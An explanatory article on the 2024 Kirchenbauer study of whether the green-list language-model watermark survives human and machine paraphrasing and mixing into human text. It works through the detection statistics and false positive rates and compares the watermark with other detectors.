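# Does the green-list watermark survive paraphrasing and mixing? The 2024 reliability study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues

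## How the green-list watermark works and why the length of the text matters

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its output. Readers do not notice it, but software with the right key can detect it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Maryland, proposed one of the best-known designs, which nudges the model towards a secret "green list" of words that changes at every step. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

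People can rewrite a machine-written text to hide its origin. In a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tested whether a detector can still find the watermark after people rewrite the text, another model paraphrases it, or someone mixes it into a longer human-written document. They posted the paper in June 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. They found that the watermark is still detectable in all three cases, given enough text.

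The 2023 paper had left this open. Its one rewriting experiment used T5-Large, a language model about a third the size of the model that wrote the text. The attack masked a random word, took a list of likely replacements from T5, put in one that differed from the original, and repeated this until it had replaced a set share of the words. Replacing words one at a time is very different from paraphrasing. The paper also excluded harder cases. It assumed that any other model the attacker could use was weaker than the watermarked one, and it left out paraphrasing by hand because that takes so much human work.

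### Generating marked text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word (800 tokens make roughly 500 to 600 English words). At each step it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which often holds 50,000 or more. The watermark acts between the scoring and the choice:

1. The software combines the last *h* tokens with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The number *h* is the context width; in the simplest version it is 1.
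2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed bias δ to the score of every green token.
4. A standard function, the softmax, turns the adjusted scores into probabilities, and the model draws the next token from them.

Then the context moves on by one token and the lists change.

The machine tests in the 2024 study use γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Adding 2 to a green token's score multiplies its odds against any red token by e², about 7.4. If the model's probability is split evenly between two words, one green and one red, the bias raises the green word's chance to 88%. But if the text so far ends in "Barack" and the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, the bias lowers that only to 99.3%, even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. The watermark therefore appears mainly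 where the model has more than one likely word to choose from, and the quality of the text suffers little.

Some texts can barely be watermarked. In their 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected share of green tokens, which depends on how widely the model spreads its probabilities. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the bound runs from 25%, when only one next token is possible, to about 71%, when all tokens are equally likely. The watermarked texts they failed to detect were mostly ones where the model had few choices, such as passages it had memorised or lists of match times in a rigid format.

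### Detecting the mark

The detector does not need the language model. It needs the key and the rule for making the lists. It goes through the text token by token, rebuilds the green list for each position from the *h* tokens before it, and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who writes without the key will hit the green list about a share γ of the time, so the test is whether the count is too high for that to be luck:

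z = (green − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens, and the z-score is how many standard deviations the green count is above the count expected for unmarked text.

If γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text of that length with 100 green tokens has a z-score of 50/6.1, or 8.2. If the detector flags everything above z = 4, 75 green tokens are enough, and it should wrongly flag unmarked text about three times in 100,000. Even a very short text can be enough for detection when the watermark is strong. One example in the 2023 paper has 28 green tokens out of 36, when 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of that happening by chance is about 6 in 10¹⁴.

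These probabilities are valid only if each token is an independent draw, which isn't the case when text repeats. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that uses the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence. The remedy in the 2023 paper is to score each repeated sequence only once, so that T counts only the tokens the detector scores.

Whoever runs the detector has to choose the score above which a text is flagged. Lowering this threshold tends to raise both the true positive rate, which is the share of watermarked texts correctly flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged. Researchers often summarize the two rates with the AUC, or area under the curve, which they get by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and measuring the area beneath. The AUC equals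 the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

The AUC can make a detector look much better than it is in practice, because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates far too high for anyone to use. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, makes this criticism. Suppose human texts have z-scores scattered around 0 and rewritten watermarked texts around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then a respectable 0.92, but only about 2% of the rewritten texts score above z = 4.

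Something like this happened in the T5 experiment, which used 200-token texts. When T5 replaced 10% of the words, the AUC fell by only 0.01, but the share of texts above z = 4 fell from 98.4% to 81.9%, and the share above z = 5 from 97.7% to 57.7%. With 30% replaced, only 35.3% stayed above z = 4, but the replacements also tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger language model predicts it. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, report a starker case for a detector that does not rely on watermarks. It had an AUC of 0.89 on one task but caught fewer than 20% of the machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%, which is already high for accusing students of cheating.

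### What one changed word does

The 2024 study assumes a rewriter who knows that a watermark exists but does not know the key, γ or *h*. A rewriter who knew these could weaken the watermark more with each edit. The 2023 paper gives the example of a 1,000-token text under a stricter version of the watermark, which bans red tokens and makes half the vocabulary green. Someone who knows the lists can change 200 tokens so that each change makes both the new token and the one after it red, which still leaves a z-score of 6.3. Someone who edits blindly produces only about 200 red tokens with the same number of changes, and the z-score stays near 19.

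Blind edits do more damage when the context is wide. Take the sentence "The ferry leaves the harbour at nine every morning", count each word as one token, and change "harbour" to "port". The new word gets a new colour. So does every later word whose green list depended on "harbour":

| | The | ferry | leaves | the | port | at | nine | every | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | redrawn | redrawn | kept | kept | kept |
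| *h* = 4 | kept | kept | kept | kept | redrawn | redrawn | redrawn | redrawn | redrawn |

Changing one word redraws two colours when *h* = 1 and five when *h* = 4. Each redrawn colour is green with probability γ, as in unmarked text. Five consecutive surviving words keep four of their original colours when *h* = 1 but only one when *h* = 4.

On this count alone, *h* = 1 would always be the better choice, but a larger *h* helps keep the green lists secret. An attacker who collects enough output can count which tokens follow which unusually often, and with *h* = 1 this could feasibly reveal many of the lists. The number of combinations to count grows rapidly with *h*. In the 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a width of 2 or 3 for the plain rule. They also describe a more elaborate rule in which the candidate token helps determine its own colour; the version in the 2024 study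 is called SelfHash.

### How much text a detector needs

The case for reliability in the 2024 study rests on two observations. Paraphrases tend to leak pieces of the original, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues put it: names, set phrases and sometimes longer fragments come through intact, and a word sequence longer than *h* keeps the colours of its later tokens. And if what comes through leaves any lasting excess of green, a detector will find it eventually, because evidence accumulates with length. (For the general claim that detection is possible with enough samples they cite *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023).)

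It takes a few lines to work out how long "eventually" is. Let ε be the relative excess of green tokens, so that the text has a green share of γ(1 + ε) instead of γ. The expected green count is γ(1 + ε)T, which exceeds the unmarked expectation by εγT. Putting this into the formula for the z-score gives

z = εγT / √(γ(1 − γ)T) = ε √(γT / (1 − γ))

and solving for the length gives

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ).

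With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, this is T = 48/ε².

| Relative excess ε | Green share of the text | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48 |
| 0.25 | 31.25% | 768 |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 4,800 |

At these lengths, the average text reaches the threshold, but about half of all texts with that excess of green tokens will still fall short. Catching nearly all of them requires longer texts.

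The length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the excess, so if the excess is halved, the detector needs four times as much text. An excess small enough to need a long report for detection can't be detected in an email, and 4,800 tokens is about 3,000 to 3,600 words, longer than many student essays. A wider context also makes the watermark more vulnerable to rewriting. If a rewriter replaces one word in five at random, a token keeps its colour only if it and the *h* tokens before it all survive, which happens 64% of the time for *h* = 1 and 33% of the time for *h* = 4. The excess shrinks by the same factor, so the length needed grows about 2.4 times for *h* = 1 and 9.3 times for *h* = 4.

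Real edits are not random, and their effect on a watermark depends on which words they change. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, measured this for the Gumbel-max watermark, a different scheme that OpenAI has implemented internally. They changed only 5% of the tokens in 400-token texts. With random synonyms, the detection rate fell from 87.8% to 64.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. When they targeted the tokens with the strongest signal, it fell to 30.2%. Finding those tokens requires the watermark key, which the rewriter in the 2024 study does not have, but a rewriter could still change some of them by chance or habit.

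The argument from length also assumes that ε does not shrink too fast as the text grows. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the z-score does not change. For example, a text with ε = 0.25 over 200 tokens and one with ε = 0.125 over 800 tokens both score about 2. Li and colleagues prove a stricter limit for the Gumbel-max scheme. When the share of tokens that still carry a signal falls faster than 1/√T, no test can drive the rates of both false alarms and misses to zero, however long the text.

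Pasting watermarked text into a longer human-written document lowers the z-score. If 200 watermarked tokens, 100 of them green, are part of a 2,000-token document that is otherwise human-written, the z-score falls from 8.2 for the watermarked passage to 2.6 for the whole document. Adding more human writing lowers it further, so the extra length makes the watermark harder to detect. The 2024 study addresses this with detectors such as WinMax, which searches for the stretch of text with the highest score.

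Longer text doesn't help if a rewrite removes all of the excess green tokens. If ε is zero, the expected z-score is zero at every length, so a book is as hard to flag as a paragraph. Some theorists argue that a good enough paraphraser can always reduce ε to zero. We can't tell from the formula whether they are right about the paraphrasers people actually use, because ε has to be measured.

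## Tests with machine paraphrasing and with watermarked text pasted into human writing

Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran most of their machine tests on text from LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model the openings of news articles from C4, a large collection of web pages, and had it continue them with the watermark switched on (γ = 0.25, δ = 2). The temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, was 0.7. They used the articles' real continuations for comparison, so that the human-written texts covered the same topics. Each measurement used more than 500 texts of each kind. On unaltered texts of 200 or 600 tokens, the detector separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999.

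### Machine paraphrasing

One of the two paraphrasers was GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time. It is much weaker than today's models but stronger than LLaMA-7B, so the test drops the 2023 paper's assumption that an attacker has only weaker models. The other was Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter model made for paraphrasing. Dipper has two settings that control how much it changes the original, ranging from hardly at all to producing almost unrelated text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set both to 40, a moderate strength.

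Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried five prompts for GPT-3.5 and chose one in which they asked it to rewrite every sentence as an expert copy-editor would, keeping the same information and roughly the same length. In another, they asked it to avoid the original's word pairs, which carry the watermark when *h* = 1, but this worked less well. None of the prompts mentions a watermark. The results therefore show how well the watermark survives when someone asks for a thorough rewrite, and a person who searched longer for a good prompt might do better at removing it.

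Paraphrasing lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 for 200-token texts and by less than 0.1 for 600-token texts, even though both Dipper and GPT-3.5 shortened the 600-token texts. Dipper's versions averaged about 500 tokens. GPT-3.5's averaged only about 300, because it tended to summarize long texts even when prompted not to.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the watermark survives. Suppose the z-scores of human-written and paraphrased texts both have a standard deviation of 1. An AUC between 0.85 and 0.95 then means that paraphrased texts have an average z-score between 1.5 and 2.3. At 180 tokens, about the average length of the shorter texts after paraphrasing, that is a relative excess ε of 0.19 to 0.30. If half the tokens in the original were green (ε = 1), the paraphrasers removed 70 to 80% of the excess. By the length formula, the average paraphrase would reach z = 4 at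 roughly 500 to 1,300 tokens. The estimate understates how much of the watermark survives if the paraphrases' scores vary more than assumed, but it predicts an AUC of at least 0.91 for a 300-token paraphrase, which fits the result for the longer texts.

A 300-token paraphrase is well short of 500 tokens, and a longer original may not help. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues started from 1,000 tokens, Dipper's paraphrases grew to about 800 tokens, but GPT-3.5's stayed at about 300. The claim that a detector succeeds "given enough text" refers to the text left after paraphrasing. A detector would have more text to test if the user paraphrased one paragraph at a time, or if it could combine several texts from the same user.

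The shortening also makes part of the evidence hard to interpret. To show how detection improves with length, Kirchenbauer and colleagues score the first 50 tokens of each text, then the first 100 and so on, and plot the AUC at each length. They report that it recovers to above 0.9 by 600 tokens, where the plot ends, under both paraphrasers. But few GPT-3.5 paraphrases are that long, and the researchers fade the curves beyond the average length to mark the greater uncertainty. The long paraphrases are also unusual because GPT-3.5 hardly condensed them, so it may have kept more of the original wording too. The right-hand end of the GPT-3.5 curve could therefore make the watermark look more robust than it is for a typical paraphrase.

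An AUC of 0.9 can also correspond to very different detection rates, even for detectors that all wrongly flag one human-written text in 1,000. If the z-scores of the human-written texts and the paraphrases both have a standard deviation of 1, the detector catches about 10% of the paraphrases. If the paraphrases' scores instead have a standard deviation of 3, because some keep much of the watermark and others almost none, it catches about 63%.

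Kirchenbauer and colleagues plot the true positive rate at this false positive rate of 0.1% in an appendix, but they don't give the values. The plot's legend seems to list the curves from highest to lowest. If so, detection is better for all the paraphrased texts than for any of the texts mixed with human writing. Their headline numbers for machine paraphrasing are all AUCs, and they never state what share of paraphrased texts a usable detector would catch.

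### Choosing the hash

How much damage a paraphrase does depends partly on the hash, the function that turns the preceding tokens and the key into a seed for the green list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compare three kinds for wider contexts:

- **Additive** adds up the numbers that stand for the *h* preceding tokens. Replacing any one of them changes the list.
- **Skip** uses only the token furthest back. Replacing the tokens in between does no harm, but adding or deleting one shifts the position and breaks the link.
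- **Min** turns each of the *h* tokens into a pseudorandom number and uses the smallest. Their order doesn't matter, and the list often survives when one of them changes.

With Min and *h* = 4, replacing one context token leaves the list unchanged three times out of five. The list stays the same if the smallest of five numbers (the old token's, the new token's and those of the three unchanged tokens) belongs to one of the unchanged tokens. Changing a token therefore redraws its own colour and, on average, 1.6 of the next four, for a total of 2.6. The total is five for Additive at the same width and two for the simple rule with *h* = 1.

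The tests with GPT-3.5 as paraphraser agree with most of this. Narrow contexts were the most robust, and as the context widened, Skip and Min stayed robust while Additive lost much of its strength. Min lowers text quality by making the text more repetitive. A common word with a small number sets the green list whenever it is among the last four tokens, so the watermark repeatedly favours the same continuations. Narrow contexts have the same problem because, with *h* = 1, the same quarter of the vocabulary is green after every "the".

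Kirchenbauer and colleagues used two versions of the watermark in their main tests. LeftHash is the simple rule with *h* = 1. SelfHash combines Min with *h* = 4 and also uses the candidate token itself to decide whether that token is green. The software must therefore check candidates one by one, which takes more computation, so in practice it checks only the 40 with the highest scores. SelfHash gave text as varied as LeftHash, is harder to reverse-engineer, and survived paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 better, so a provider can make the rule harder to discover without making the watermark easier to remove by paraphrasing. The number of redrawn colours would lead us to expect a small advantage for LeftHash instead, and the paper does not explain the difference.

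### Code, legal text and short answers

Kirchenbauer and colleagues repeated the paraphrasing tests on code from GitHub, legal documents, medical papers and patents, with three models of similar size. The watermark was weakest in code, because its syntax often leaves only one sensible next token, while news articles leave many. It was also weak in legal text, probably because of the rigid formatting. For both, the AUC was clearly lower than for news even before paraphrasing.

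After paraphrasing, the watermark was still harder to detect in code than in news. Detection in medical text was close to that in news. The paper's results for legal text are described inconsistently. In the discussion, detection is about as good as for news, but a figure caption groups law with code among the weaker results.

Of the three models, Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, had the lowest z-scores in every domain. Its next-token probabilities seem to be more concentrated, which limits how often the watermark can change the token chosen. Most people use models trained in this way, so the results for plain LLaMA may somewhat overstate how detectable the watermark is in practice.

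Short factual answers carry almost no watermark. On 1,000 questions from the TriviaQA quiz dataset, watermarked answers from two chat models had average z-scores between 0.5 and 1.3, too low for a detector to find the watermark. Watermarking changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Pasting watermarked text into human writing

People often use only part of what a model writes. To imitate this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues inserted watermarked passages into human-written text and varied the number of passages and their share of the document. They write "CP-3-10%" for a copy-paste test with three watermarked passages that together make up 10% of the text, or about 33 tokens each in a 1,000-token document.

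Unlike paraphrasing, pasting leaves the watermarked words unchanged, but the surrounding text dilutes the signal. If a fraction *f* of the document has a relative excess of ε and the rest has none, the excess for the whole document is *f*ε. By the length formula, the document must then be 1/*f*² times as long as a fully watermarked text to be detected equally reliably. It must be 16 times as long if a quarter of it is watermarked, and 100 times as long if a tenth is.

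As an illustration, take a 600-token document in which half of the watermarked tokens and a quarter of the others are green:

| Watermarked tokens | z-score of the whole document | z-score of the watermarked tokens alone |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 150 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

With 150 watermarked tokens, the document as a whole scores just below a threshold of z = 4, but the watermarked passage alone scores far above it. A detector applied only to that passage would find the watermark.

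WinMax looks for the watermarked passage by scoring every continuous stretch of the document. A 600-token document has about 180,000 stretches, so some will score high by luck. Six green tokens in a row are enough for z = 4.2, and about one in ten human-written texts of 600 tokens contains such a run. WinMax therefore needs a higher threshold than the ordinary test, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues set it by running the detector on human-written text. In the example, the 150-token passage, which scores 7.1, would still stand out. The 60-token passage scores 4.5, which human-written text sometimes reaches by chance.

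WinMax performed about as well as the ordinary z-score at most mixing levels and clearly better when only 10% of the text was watermarked. Splitting the watermarked text into several pieces makes the search harder, because a stretch that covers all of them also includes the human writing between them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for unusually long runs of green tokens, but it did not improve detection.

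The paper's text gives two incompatible results for documents with a quarter of the text watermarked. Its introduction reports an AUC above 0.95 for 150 watermarked tokens in a 600-token passage. Its section on copy-paste tests reports an AUC below 0.85 for 600 tokens with 25% watermarked, and below 0.7 for 200 tokens. Neither passage names the detector or the hash. The detector probably doesn't explain the difference, since WinMax and the ordinary z-score performed about equally well at this level of mixing.

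A rough calculation supports the introduction over the later section. If half of the watermarked tokens are green and all z-scores have a standard deviation of 1, a document with 25% watermarked text should give an AUC of about 0.99 at 600 tokens and 0.93 at 200. With 10% watermarked, the values are 0.84 and 0.72, close to the low figures in the later section, which may have mislabelled the 10% results as 25%. The paper's charts plot the AUC at both levels of mixing but give no exact values. The calculation suggests that a 600-token document is often detectable with 150 watermarked tokens and much harder to detect with 60.

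### Comparison with other detectors

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the watermark with three other ways to detect machine-written text, this time starting from 1,000-token texts:

- **Retrieval** needs a provider that stores everything its model writes. The detector searches this database for the closest match to the text in question.
- **RADAR** is a classifier that its developers trained against a paraphraser whose task was to fool it.
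- **DetectGPT** changes small parts of the text 100 times and checks whether a language model finds the original more probable than the variants, as it usually does for machine-written text.

Retrieval did as well as the watermark or better on text that GPT-3.5 or Dipper had paraphrased. This makes sense because retrieval matches shared words in any order, while watermark detection depends on words keeping the same neighbours. But the database held only the outputs from the experiment. A commercial provider would have to search far more text, where chance resemblances are more common.

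RADAR was reasonably good on paraphrases, especially those by GPT-3.5. DetectGPT was by far the worst, and on longer texts it even tended to score human writing higher than the paraphrases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues were unsure why it did so badly with LLaMA, but suspected that it needs careful tuning for the model it is meant to detect.

On mixed documents, the watermark beat all three alternatives at false positive rates below 10%, and WinMax had a large lead when only 10% of the text was watermarked. Greater length helped watermark detection but hurt retrieval and RADAR. Retrieval compares the whole document with the stored output, so every added human sentence makes the two less similar. RADAR also scores the document as a whole, and human writing lowers that score. Human writing adds noise to the watermark test but doesn't cancel the excess of green tokens, so the z-score still rises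 with length if the watermarked share stays the same.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because WinMax searches for the watermarked stretch and the other detectors had no such search. Looking up each paragraph separately might remove much of a retrieval system's disadvantage on mixed documents. RADAR can process only 512 tokens, so the rest of a longer document was left out.

The mixed documents also differed between detectors. For the watermark and RADAR, Kirchenbauer and colleagues pasted machine-written passages into human writing. For retrieval and DetectGPT, they pasted unwatermarked machine text into watermarked machine text written from the same prompt, mostly because this was convenient to implement. They argue that this, if anything, favored retrieval, because the surrounding text resembled the stored output more than a random document would. If they are right, the difference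 does not explain why retrieval did worse than the watermark, but the size of the watermark's lead is still based on scores from different documents.

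## The test with human writers and the strict false positive rate

People who want to hide where a text came from can also rewrite it by hand. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this with 14 computer science graduate students, some of them native English speakers. They report that the watermark is detectable after 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

### How the test worked

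The students worked in one 90-minute session. Each saw a question and a watermarked answer, and had to rewrite the answer in their own words while keeping its meaning and length. They knew the goal was to make the watermark undetectable, but knew only that it consisted of "invisible patterns", not that it depends on which word follows which. The researchers asked them to spend at most ten minutes on each text, and allowed dictionaries and thesauruses but banned AI tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly. The three students with the lowest detection scores would each win a $100 gift card.

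Vicuna answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Its output is harder to watermark than plain LLaMA's, so the researchers raised the bias δ from 2 to 4, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 55 instead of 7.4. From 2,758 questions they chose 60 whose answers were longer than 200 tokens, had a z-score above 9, contained little repetition and were fairly close in meaning to a human answer. Each student rewrote about four texts, and no text went to more than one student.

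A rewriter could remove any watermark by writing about something else. To rule this out, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the rewrites with the originals using P-SP, an automatic score for how similar two texts are in meaning. A human-written text and a model's continuation of the same opening score just under 0.5. The researchers took 0.7 as the level of an expert paraphrase, and all the students scored far above it, so they kept the meaning. The score doesn't measure how thoroughly they reworded the answers, because a lightly edited copy would score even higher.

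### What "800 tokens" means

The students weakened the watermark more than Dipper or GPT-3.5 did. The average z-score across students reached 4 after about 800 tokens, or 500 words, but individual results varied widely. The detector detected the watermark in the text of writers 15 and 22 after about 250 tokens. Writer 13 removed so much of the watermark that detecting it would have required more text than this student submitted.

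Kirchenbauer and colleagues combined all the passages that a student had rewritten and tracked the z-score as the text grew, so the 800 tokens span several passages. They had asked Vicuna for answers of 200 to 300 words, so 800 tokens correspond to roughly two or three answers.

The length formula, T = 48/ε², shows how much of the watermark was left. If detection takes 800 tokens, ε is √(48/800), or about 0.245, so about 31% of the tokens are green, compared with 25% by chance. In a 200-token original with a z-score of 9, about 53% are green.

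| Text | Relative excess ε | Green share | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-token original with z = 9 | 1.10 | 53% | 40 |
| Rewrites by writers 15 and 22 | 0.44 | 36% | 250 |
| Average rewrite | 0.245 | 31% | 800 |

By this estimate, the average student removed almost 80% of the excess green tokens. The exact share depends on the originals, which varied in length and score. Even writers 15 and 22 removed about 60%, although the paper describes their rewriting as having no substantial effect on the watermark.

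A teacher usually judges one text at a time. With 31% green tokens, rewritten answers of 300 tokens have an average z-score of only 2.4. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, about 6% of them exceed z = 4. The 800-token result is more relevant to someone who can combine several texts from the same person, such as a platform with all the posts from one account.

The false positive rate in the abstract is also slightly too strict for this result, because a threshold of z = 4 corresponds to 3.2 false positives in 100,000. A rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a threshold of about 4.26, which takes about 910 tokens to reach at the same green share. Both rates assume a single test at a length chosen in advance. A detector that checks the score after every new text and stops as soon as it passes 4 has more chances to flag an innocent writer.

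In their conclusion, Kirchenbauer and colleagues say more cautiously that human writers cannot reliably remove the watermark from 1,000 words, about twice as much text as 800 tokens.

### Selected texts and a stronger watermark

Fourteen people in one session are too few to show how well a skilled and patient rewriter could do. The average result also matters less than usual, because the people who most want to evade detection may be more like writer 13 than like the average student.

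The choice of texts probably made detection easier. Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded weakly watermarked answers because the students would have little watermark to remove. That is reasonable for measuring how much people remove, but a detector in everyday use would also have to handle weaker answers. Suppose an original has 40% green tokens instead of 53%. At 200 tokens its z-score is 4.9, so the detector still catches the unedited text. But if a rewriter removes the same proportion of the excess green tokens as the average student did, detection takes about 2,700 tokens instead of 800.

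The stronger bias matters for the same reason. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested another chat version of LLaMA with γ = 0.25 and one token of context. They replaced 30% of the tokens at random and set the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000. The detector caught 58% of the altered answers with δ = 4, but only 5% with δ = 2. We therefore can't assume the 800-token result would hold at the bias used in the machine tests.

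A bias of 4 also made the answers worse. Nine other students compared pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked answers to the same question and chose the better answer in each pair. The two answers differed in length by at most 50 tokens. The students preferred the unwatermarked answer in 109 of 177 ratings, or 62%. If the ratings were independent and people had no preference, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 400 studies.

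Some watermarks do less visible harm to the text. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a watermark based on the Gumbel-max method and a preference test with 6,000 pairs of answers. Annotators called a tie on 79% of the pairs and preferred the watermarked answer in 50.9% of the rest. But this watermark was also harder to detect. The detector was tested on 6,000 answers to the same sets of questions, averaging about 150 tokens each. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 63.3% of them before any rewriting.

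### How often the detector flags human writing

The rate of 3.2 in 100,000 comes from a formula, not from a count of false positives. In the machine tests, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured false positive rates on human-written texts, but a sample of about 500 is far too small to check a rate this low. They write in an appendix that their analyses use measured rates instead of theoretical ones, but the 800-token result uses a theoretical rate.

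The formula is slightly wrong even when every token is an independent draw, because it assumes that the number of green tokens is normally distributed. With γ = 0.25, high counts are somewhat more common than a normal distribution predicts. For a 200-token text, the exact probability of reaching the 75 green tokens needed for z > 4 is about 6 in 100,000.

Repeated word sequences, such as "Barack Obama" in the earlier example, can cause much larger errors. Suppose every word pair in a 400-token text occurs exactly twice. The text has only 200 independent colours, and the detector counts each one twice. The expected green share is still 25%, but the standard deviation of the count is √2 times what the formula assumes. A z-score of 4 is then only 2.8 true standard deviations above the mean. Unmarked text of this kind exceeds that score about 230 times in 100,000.

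Human writing contains plenty of repetition. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*, which keeps repeating the line that Brutus is an honourable man. Repeated formatting can be worse. Fernandez and colleagues found an unmarked text about a genus of insects that contained a long series of line breaks, and the z-test gave its score a probability of 10⁻²¹.

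This was an extreme case, but the problem was general. Fernandez and colleagues ran a million tests on human-written Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, using 100,000 passages and ten keys. The z-test flagged far more of them than the formula predicts, especially when the context was narrow. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a smaller test with a similar result: at a nominal rate of 1%, the z-test flagged 12 of 500 unmarked texts, or 2.4%. (The nominal rate is the one that the formula predicts.)

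In their appendix, Kirchenbauer and colleagues show that the uncorrected LeftHash detector flags slightly more human text than the formula predicts, and that scoring each repeated sequence only once brings the rate close to the prediction. Fernandez and colleagues made the same correction and replaced the normal approximation with an exact binomial test. The predicted and measured rates then matched for every version that used at least one token of context. Cai and colleagues justify the correction theoretically for the Gumbel-max watermark by deriving an optimal detection rule that also discards repeats.

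The correction matters more for some languages than for others. *ByteMark* (2026) describes a related watermark that works on the bytes encoding a text instead of on tokens. When its detector counted repeats, 0.48% of the tests on human-written Chinese texts gave a z-score above 4, about 150 times the nominal rate. When it counted each sequence once, none of the 7,500 tests did. The inflation was much smaller for English.

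The largest direct check of the two versions in the 2024 study comes from Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, a paper about letting outsiders run a watermark test without revealing their text. They ran the detectors on a million unmarked web texts of 255 tokens each:

| Nominal false positive rate | Expected false positives | LeftHash | SelfHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10,939 | 7,700 |
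| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,218 | 1,514 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 139 | 409 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 136 |

LeftHash comes close to the nominal rate at every level. It is the default in the 2024 study, so the human test presumably used it too. If so, the strict false positive rate is roughly right as long as the detector ignores repeats. Counts this small are imprecise, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the 10 false positives runs from 4 to 19.

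SelfHash produced almost 14 times as many false positives as expected at the strictest level. Luan and colleagues do not explain why, but the Min hash may be responsible. It lets a single context token determine the green list, so different word sequences can have the same green list. If "the" has the smallest number in the context, "of" gets the same colour in "the end of", "the edge of" and "the back of". A detector that ignores only exact repeats still counts all three. This could explain the excess at strict levels, but not why SelfHash flagged fewer texts than expected at 1 in 100.

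If a university tested 100,000 human-written essays of this length at the strictest level, it could expect about one false accusation with LeftHash and about 14 with SelfHash. The finding that SelfHash better survived paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 still holds, because it did not rely on the formula. But to use SelfHash at such a low false positive rate, a university would have to set the threshold by testing a very large number of human-written texts. That threshold would be higher than the one the formula gives, so the detector would also need more text to catch a rewrite.

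## Claims that the watermark can be removed, and later re-tests

Some researchers have argued on theoretical grounds that a good enough rewriter can always remove a watermark. Later experiments have tested both this argument and the measurements by Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

### A limit for every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a limit on how well any detector can tell machine-written text from human writing. The limit depends on the total variation distance *d* between the two, which is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text belongs to the set and the probability that a human's text does. It is 0 if humans and machines are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

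Every detector flags some set of texts. By the definition of *d*, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most *d*. Applying this at every threshold gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2

If *d* = 0.1, the AUC cannot exceed 0.595, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1% catches at most 11% of machine-written texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require *d* to be at least 0.89.

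Sadasivan and colleagues expect *d* to shrink as language models improve. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the larger versions' output was closer to human text. The estimate is crude because they had to sort the vocabulary into five groups of tokens to make the calculation feasible.

A watermark can escape this trend because the provider deliberately makes the model's text different from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that *d* can be close to 1 for a watermarked model, but they apply the same inequality to a paraphraser's text and human text with the same content. If the paraphraser chooses its words as people do, a detector will flag both about equally often, so it must either miss the paraphrases or wrongly flag the human text. In principle, any watermark can be removed by an ideal paraphraser, which keeps the content and draws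 freely from all the ways of expressing it.

This argument has a gap, because the content itself can carry some of the watermark. Suppose a model picks Lisbon over Porto as its example of a port city because "Lisbon" is green after "in". A faithful rewrite will probably still contain "in Lisbon", whoever writes it. A detector might then flag people who rewrite this text without flagging many who write about port cities on their own. This effect is probably small, but it means a low false positive rate on ordinary human writing doesn't rule out detecting a very good paraphrase.

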